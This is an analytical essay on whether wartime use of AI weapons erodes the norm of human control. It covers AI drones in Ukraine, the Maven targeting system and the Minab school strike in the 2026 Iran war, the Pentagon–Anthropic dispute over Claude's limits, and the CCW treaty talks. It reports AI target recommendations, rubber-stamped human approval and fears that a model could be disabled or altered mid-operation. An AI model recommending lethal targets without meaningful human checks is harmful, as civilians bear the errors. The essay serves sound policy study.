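In early 2025 Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS found that soldiers made the decision to attack themselves and could override the software. They wanted as much autonomy as possible in other tasks, but even their long-term plan left that decision to people. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, took a similar view in Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI* (2026): "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield". According to Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026), he also argued that democracies that do not invest in military AI risk being unable to defend themselves.

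UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that the ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on any use of AI in that stage. Such a ban would outlaw the target lock that Ukrainian pilots rely on, so UNITED24 Media's account is more likely to be right. UNITED24 Media also reported that Ukraine still had no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons.

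Yet in the same month Meduza reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, had said Ukraine's forces were testing, in Russian-occupied Crimea, AI systems that select targets independently. No reports of deaths had followed. The ministry may not count a trial as operation. But these trials are attacks on real targets, as the Bakhmut test was, and if the rule exempts trials, an army can do a good deal of fighting without being bound by it.

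Russia has said at the talks in Geneva that people should keep control of such weapons but that each state should decide how. Russia could therefore say that the operators who programmed the petrol station into the drone were in control of it. Neither Meduza's nor The Insider's account of the strike includes a Russian explanation, so it is unclear whether Moscow would defend the strike this way or deny it.

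### How strong are the precedents?

Nobody in the Ukrainian government has publicly claimed a right to do what Kokhanovskyy described. He presented it as a one-off, and the ministry's present rules would forbid it. This does less damage to the norm of human control than an open defence would. But the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment applies only if a state excuses its act, and the Ukrainian government has offered no excuse because it has neither confirmed nor denied the test. Other governments could not object for two years because the test was secret, so their silence in that time cannot count as consent.

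The closest thing to a defence came from outside the government. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called the idea of keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. Human approval may become a formality, as in Gaza, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes this risk in Ukraine.

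Hoskins was describing how states behave, but a government could also use survival to justify autonomous attacks. That argument resembles the one in Admiral Raeder's memorandum of October 1939, which put decisive success ahead of existing law. Ukraine has a better case than Raeder had, since it is defending itself against invasion and its drones reportedly hit soldiers and a truck. But the argument sets no limit on what a state may do to survive.

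The Russian strike drew criticism, but the critics objected to different things. A Ukrainian commander quoted in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) called such drones "a risk for the whole world". Analysts warned of the danger of leaving machines to interpret the laws of war. Rebecca Gordon's commentary *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) demanded that people retake control. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) accepted that responsible governments would use autonomous weapons but objected to using them against civilians.

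These grounds would lead to different verdicts on the next strike. Suppose a drone with no link to an operator finds and destroys an army fuel depot without hurting any civilians. The strike is acceptable by the standard in Help Net Security, but by Gordon's the drone has still made a decision that belongs to a person. Protests about dead civilians support an already well-established prohibition. They do little to support a requirement for human control unless the critics would also object to the depot strike or to the case of the two soldiers near Bakhmut.

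Zaporizhzhia matters more as a precedent than Bakhmut, mainly because Russia seems to have used the drones there repeatedly. It sent them in waves over months. Small Wars Journal argues that the first state to make autonomous killing normal will change expectations for everyone, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether. So far there is no sign of a chain of reprisals like the one over the bombing of cities. Ukraine has not cited the Russian drones as a reason for its trials in Crimea. Both armies face jamming, which gives each a reason to automate even if the other does not.

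Some lawyers already treat the war as a turning point. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post from the Lieber Institute, a centre on the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, calls the requirement that a person approve every lethal attack "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine". It would instead hold commanders responsible for the software and the areas they select. This description goes too far, because Ukraine's rules still contain the requirement, and Meduza reports that until now armies had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. But a writer who cites the war as a reason to adopt a looser standard is using it as a precedent, even if the description is inaccurate.

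Any protest will also depend on evidence. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky because several drones failed to explode and the Russians had left the software readable. Ukraine already encrypts the AI software on its own drones to stop Russia from copying it. If Russia also encrypts its software, investigators may recover a drone's camera and computer without being able to show what the drone was programmed to find.

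## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the dispute over company limits

American commanders were more open about AI than either army in Ukraine, saying publicly that they were using it against Iran and that people made every final decision. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. The afternoon before, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. According to press reports, the military was still using it in a targeting system called Maven when the bombing started.

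### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018. The main product today is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes a platform that puts data from many sources on one screen and offers tools for each stage of an attack. These tools spot, identify and track objects or people, propose and rank courses of action, match weapons to targets, estimate harm to civilians, and assess the damage afterwards.

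Staff can plan a strike in minutes, rather than hours or days, by clicking and dragging within a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Pentagon data reported in 2024 showed that Maven recognised objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The software may have improved since.

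Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but named none of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. But only press reports say that Claude was used in Maven during the Iran war, and they don't make clear exactly what it did there. Anthropic may not know either, because it cannot see what the Pentagon types into the model.

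### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a rate that RUSI says was unprecedented for them in modern times. Cooper said the AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot".

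A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't show how long an officer spent on each, because many people review targets at once and planners draw up lists before a war. At half an hour per target, a thousand reviews would take 500 hours, which 63 people could complete in an eight-hour shift. The 20-second figure from Gaza came from an officer who reviewed targets himself, and the American total doesn't support a similar estimate.

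Software that gathers the evidence in minutes could leave a reviewer more time to question it. The Pentagon has not described how long its officers took or what they looked at, so it is unclear whether this happened in the war. Cooper presented the speed as an advantage over the enemy, which suggests that commanders used at least some of the time they saved to strike more.

### The school in Minab

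On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school shares a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security considers lawful targets.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to the American broadcaster KEYT, while Chatham House gives Iran's figure as at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the toll at 175 or more. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg investigated the strike in September and found that at least 123 children had died. Even by the lowest count, American forces had rarely killed so many civilians in one incident in recent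 decades.

The Trump administration first blamed Iran for the strike, without offering evidence. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded that the strike had broken the laws of war and was more than an innocent error, because the military had a duty to take every feasible precaution.

An independent investigator's findings reached US Central Command in April, but the Pentagon did not publish them. An official explained to CNN that the failures went back years and needed further study. In July, members of Congress called for the findings to be released (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

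### Old records and a quick approval

Accounts of the strike agree that one cause was that American intelligence still treated the building as part of the naval base. Satellite pictures showed that walls and a separate entrance had since been added, and public sources showed a school there. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

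Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare new satellite photographs with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. RUSI also attributes the error to people, and thinks cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm probably made it more likely. Congress had created a Pentagon office for that work, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back soon after taking office, according to The Public's Radio. Early in the war he complained of "stupid rules of engagement".

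Bloomberg's account, based on officials involved in the unreleased review, gives AI a larger role. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline presents one of these four causes as the whole explanation. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person still made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

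Palantir and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. Maven may have worked as designed on a false record and still have moved the target from the database to a missile strike before the remaining staff could catch the mistake. To show that AI made the difference, investigators would have to establish that the slower process it replaced would have included a new review of the photographs. People outside the military cannot determine that without its records.

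A longer look at the same screen would probably not have saved the school, because the reviewer needed information from outside the system, such as a current photograph or a public map. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* also made his decision in person, but he lacked the one fact that might have stopped him. The strike on Minab may well have complied with a rule that requires a human to approve every attack.

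Some targeting experts want more automation in response. Software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine. After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced a similar programme using AI agents. Such a check could have caught this error, since the school was on public record. But the US Army also promised technical fixes for Patriot's misclassifications, and crews kept trusting the system in the meantime.

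In response to the first reports of the Minab strike, the White House said that the United States "does not target civilians". Under the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, that statement supports the rule protecting civilians. The UN mission went further than Human Rights Watch and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Senate Democrats asked Hegseth whether the military had used AI to select the target. But as long as officials describe the strike as a mistake about one building, they do not have to say how thoroughly the military must check targets recommended by software.

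### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American officials, including those at the treaty talks, have said that the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the setting.

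The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even ones that attack people. It requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need. It covers weapons but not separate planning software such as Maven, and it does not specify how long an officer must spend on a target that Maven proposes or what evidence the officer must see. Cooper's promise that humans "always" decide goes further than the directive, but it is just as vague about what deciding involves.

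Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 pushed commanders to adopt AI faster. According to RUSI, military exercises that do not include AI now face a budget review. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services at the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War.

An "any lawful use" clause excludes every limit that is not yet law, including emerging norms such as a general requirement of human control. American law does not prohibit a weapon that chooses its own human targets, as long as its use complies with the laws of war, and a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

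### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon had accepted limits of this kind for two years. Anthropic's terms for national security customers were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Under those terms, the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

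In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked the company to replace its restrictions with a promise to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

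Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a military supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that would have let him treat Claude as essential and demand it without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

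Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do business with it. He made the formal determination on 3 March 2026, though people often date the designation to his post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order that gives the 3 March date. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

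### The case for each side

Michael's memorandum of 2 March set out the Pentagon's reasons. He wrote that a model is a "black box" to its buyer and that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during an operation. He also cited the company's criticism in the press and said it had wanted a part in operational decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about a sensitive military operation. The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

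The political argument is simpler and stronger than the technical one. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders can't be sure a tool will work when they need it if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

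Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation, including the one in January, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its limits existed only as written terms, because the company could not see how the military used Claude, alter a model once the Pentagon was running it, or shut it down. If that is right, the Pentagon faced no danger of a sudden shutdown, but Anthropic also could not find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms.

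### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and she found no evidence of such a risk. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could reach into a running model, and argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version. She concluded that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. One of her reasons was that the government was still working with the company on Mythos, a newer model with strong hacking abilities.

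The federal appeals court in Washington considered a 2018 law with a broader definition. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

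The two courts disagree less about the laws than the results suggest. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts do disagree about motive. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought the 2018 law was meant for deceit, not for a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

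On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, since it had overturned three major panel rulings for the executive since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

Other suppliers were ready to take Anthropic's place. In 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements totaling $800 million with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal message obtained by the press. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, and Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified military work.

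### Can a contract carry a norm?

A contract binds only its signatories, but its terms can strengthen an emerging norm. Anthropic's clause on autonomous warfare was more specific than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the military used Claude for two years, which showed that an army could operate under the clause. If every leading supplier had insisted on the same clause, the Pentagon would have had to accept it, do without the best models or build its own.

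However, the clause was a weaker support than it looked. Anthropic could not detect a violation and, having written the limit, could also drop it. Its argument on weapons also rested mainly on what Claude could not yet do reliably. A more reliable model would remove that objection, but not the objection that a human must make the decision to kill.

Anthropic's clause prohibited weapons that kill without a human decision, but it did not cover the practice that mattered most in Iran, which was using software to help an officer choose a thousand targets in a day. If Claude was in Maven on 28 February, the military could have used it in every strike, including the one on Minab, without breaking the terms the two sides had just disputed.

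Hegseth claimed the right to decide how to use Claude, within the law, without a supplier's permission, but the Pentagon never announced that it wanted to put Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon. His position did less harm to the norm of human control than an open defence of autonomous killing would have. But he punished a company for keeping a limit that his department had accepted for two years, and one court has let him do so under the 2018 law. If that court's ruling stands, a supplier that insists on human control as a condition of sale risks losing more than the contract. Under Lin's ruling, the government may buy elsewhere but may not punish the company for its views. Even then, the limit would have little effect on the armed forces unless OpenAI, Google and the others also insisted on it.

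## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause lets the American armed forces do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Diplomats in Geneva have argued since 2013 over whether to add legal rules on autonomous weapons. Their talks left a dated record of each government's position, which helps test whether wartime use destroys new norms. If it does, some governments that were open to a rule should have turned against it after their armies used such weapons, and they might have cited the fighting as a reason.

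### One objection is enough

The CCW is a general convention with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last restricted a weapon in the mid-1990s, when they banned blinding lasers and tightened the rules on landmines. They adopted their most recent protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, in 2003.

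A government seldom has to use its veto openly. It can ask for softer wording, and the others usually give way because otherwise there would be no text. It can also use up days of a short conference by objecting to the agenda or to who may speak.

Supporters of a treaty have put up with this because the CCW includes the countries whose weapons matter most. A ban without the United States and Russia would lack the states that Finnemore and Sikkink call critical. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. Most governments still preferred the CCW in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

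### Responsibility without control, 2013 to 2021

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them.

The group's main early achievement was a set of eleven guiding principles, agreed in 2019. They state that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They do not require a person to control the weapon, so an army could satisfy the principle on responsibility by naming an officer who answers for an attack, even if nobody was able to watch or stop it.

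The omission was deliberate. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that the two governments objected to references to human control, apparently at the 2019 session. Russia also objected to the idea that the group might develop rules.

The next round of expert talks, in 2020 and 2021, ended without an agreed report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. At the parties' review conference in December 2021, many countries wanted a ban. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states that opposed one. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months later.

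### "Control", "judgment" and "context-appropriate"

Governments that want strict rules have mostly asked for "meaningful human control". The United States has preferred "human judgment", the phrase in its 2012 directive. Control suggests that someone can shape what the weapon does and stop it, whereas a commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, and then have no further influence. The operators of the Bakhmut drones arguably used judgment when they chose the search area but had no control over what the drones attacked.

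In 2024 the expert group's new chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, began keeping a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. It came to include the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most governments endorsed this phrase in 2025, partly because it includes both "control" and "judgment". "Context-appropriate" also allows for the difference between stopping a missile and choosing a house to bomb. But the phrase does not specify who decides what is appropriate. That will usually be the army using the weapon, which could describe ten seconds at a console as appropriate.

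Bruun and colleagues report a deeper disagreement about whether the phrase describes a legal duty. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the laws of war already implicitly require human control and judgment. The United States argued that control and judgment are useful for complying with the law but not required by it. India and Israel worried that the phrase might create duties at every stage from design to use.

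The American position affects customary law, which depends on legal belief as well as practice. If a government keeps people in control for decades but insists that it does so only as good practice, it does not help make human control a legal rule. It also does not break the law by giving up human control, as long as its attacks are otherwise lawful.

The definition of the weapons also changed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. India, Japan and Singapore had wanted all three verbs because they feared that a looser definition would include guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland thought that "select" already covered identification and that adding "identify" would narrow the text too much.

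Neither version covers Lavender or Maven. The three-verb version might also give Russia an argument about the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia, since their operators had identified the petrol station before launch. China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insisted on keeping the word "lethal", pointing out that it was in the group's mandate. Critics said this could exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy objects.

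The definition leaves out some of what armies were already doing, which is one sign that practice has shaped a norm. But the argument for the third verb was about guided missiles, which are much older than the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the three countries that pressed for it were not fighting in either war.

### Votes in New York

By the end of 2025 the General Assembly had voted three times on resolutions about autonomous weapons that Austria sponsored with other states.

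| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Israel | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | for | abstained | against |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | for | abstained | against |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | against | against | against |

The totals hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the United States and Israel switched to voting against. Belarus, Burundi and North Korea cast the other three votes against in 2025, while China, Iran, Poland and Türkiye were among those abstaining. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shift to factors including the change of administration in Washington, rising international tension and objections to the wording. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", which a government opposed to negotiations had reason to dislike.

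The United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported in 2024. The American delegation explained that the text risked "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution passed the full Assembly by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. A third resolution, on AI in nuclear command, urged nuclear powers to keep humans in control of any launch. The United States voted against that too, in a committee vote of 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

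The United States objected to international regulation of AI. Klare connects this objection with Trump's aim of winning a "race" for dominance in AI. The American delegation did not say that a war had shown such rules to be unworkable.

### Promises outside the treaty

Two other efforts sought commitments from governments that would not be legally binding. One was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Nearly sixty governments endorsed it, though Russia and China did not. It covers targeting software as well as weapons, and it calls for states to train users to understand what a system can do and to guard against automation bias. These provisions come closer than the Geneva drafts to what officers described in Gaza. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the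 Military Domain*, record the main criticism, that the declaration never defines "responsible".

The Netherlands and South Korea meanwhile started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The United States endorsed the blueprint from the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the document from the third, in Spain in February 2026, which only 35 of the 85 governments attending signed, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. BTW Media quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, calling the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which states favour restraint but fear that their enemies will not follow.

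In three years, the United States had gone from writing a voluntary declaration to refusing one in Spain, about three weeks before it began bombing Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* suggests that REAIM could take over some of the training and assistance work "previously done" under the American declaration, which implies that this work has lapsed.

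### What the experts cut, September 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the group had to report to the review conference that November. In March, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. On the Thursday, with a day and a half left, the chair, In den Bosch, circulated a revised draft and explained his changes. A transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that he had removed the former paragraph 34. Some delegations rejected its use of "shall", which they thought sounded like a treaty. In den Bosch thought that "should" might weaken duties states already had, so he cut the paragraph and suggested that future negotiators could return to it. Austria regretted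 the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

The paragraph shows how consensus can keep the clearest sentences out of a text. The chair could not keep the strong verb without losing some delegations' support, and the weak verb would have done harm, so the text omitted the point.

Most delegations that spoke were ready to accept the draft, but several said it should not be weakened further. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further. Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium that "the only way to build from here is up". Russia also called the draft a step in the right direction. The American delegate was content with its structure but wanted it to distinguish clearly between legal principles and everything else, the same point the United States had made about human control in 2025.

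The chair then moved the four paragraphs that included the role of people to an informal evening meeting, so the transcript does not show how delegates negotiated them. American and Russian opposition put the outcome in doubt on Friday, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), but the group adopted a report by consensus that day.

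The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) (roughly, "AI weapons with a lower threshold for 'human control'") that wording on human control and on protection had dropped out of the text. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* ("Killer robots without red lines"), similarly concluded that governments had defined the weapons but diluted control over them. Some references to control and judgment remained, but according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that they set no new legal standard and did not require constant human control over a weapon.

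Human Rights Watch was more hopeful in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It criticized the report for understating the progress states had made but thought it was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

### Five days and a night in November

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 CCW parties said they were ready to negotiate. By August 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join the call, and the United States wanted to leave controls largely to individual states. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising the Guardian, describes the Irish-led plan for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

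The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled at once, because Russia objected to letting observers speak. Løvold (2026) had predicted this the day before in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, and explained that the dispute mainly concerned the European Union.

At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the coalition's new count. According to Jurist, the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, so not all 98 were firm supporters. It still suggests that about three-quarters of the parties would not have blocked one.

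*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) is the most detailed account of what happened next. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and parts of his account are second-hand because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Other reports agree with him about the result.

At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Others wanted the new document mainly to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

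On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the majority settled for a document with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three both phrases were gone. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the conference ended just before five on Saturday morning.

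The result looks less drastic beside the group's earlier mandates, which the United Nations (2022) and the United Nations (2025) reproduce:

- In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".
- In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.
- In 2026 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and again left the legal status open.

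The group may now write a whole document, while before it could only collect parts of one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, had reason to call that a "significant step forward". But the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a text, which commits them to working on it, whereas "negotiate" would have committed them to bargaining over obligations. The wording also leaves out "prohibitions and restrictions", so they have not agreed that the document must forbid anything. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party will be able to block the protocol then too.

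### Which came first, the use or the opposition?

Russia apparently resisted references to human control in 2019, opposed a ban in 2021 and voted against all three resolutions. Its drone strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 came later, so the strike cannot explain these positions. At most, the war gave Russia a stronger reason to keep a position it already held.

The United States also opposed a binding ban before the recent wars, but its attitude to weaker commitments changed. It voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and wrote the political declaration, then rejected the 2025 resolutions and the 2026 summit text. All of these refusals came before the Iran war, in which the same administration used AI on a large scale.

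Israel best fits the claim that use hardens opposition. It moved from abstaining to voting no after two years of war in Gaza. But it had already opposed a ban in 2021, and it changed its vote in the same year as the United States, its main ally. The resolution also did not cover the targeting programs Israel used in Gaza. The timing alone cannot show whether the war, the alliance or the wording mattered most.

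Ukraine's position has not hardened in the same way. In 2025 it co-sponsored the resolution on military AI, and it neither opposed nor abstained on the one about autonomous weapons. It also signed the summit text in Spain, but it was not among the 42 states that said in 2025 they were ready to negotiate. Ukraine, which is fighting for survival with drones, seems to have accepted scrutiny while avoiding a commitment that might limit its weapons.

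Countries near the war took different positions. Poland abstained in 2025, while Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden joined the 42. India, farther away, voted against the first resolution in 2023 but neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. The number of governments willing to negotiate rose throughout the years when armies used these systems most, so the record gives little support to the idea that early use drove governments away from the norm. It fits the sceptical view better, at least for Russia and the United States, which had reservations from the start.

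Existing military practice may still have shaped the major powers' opposition, since they already had automated air defences and guided weapons to protect when the talks began. The record can separate their opposition from the use of AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but not from those older weapons.

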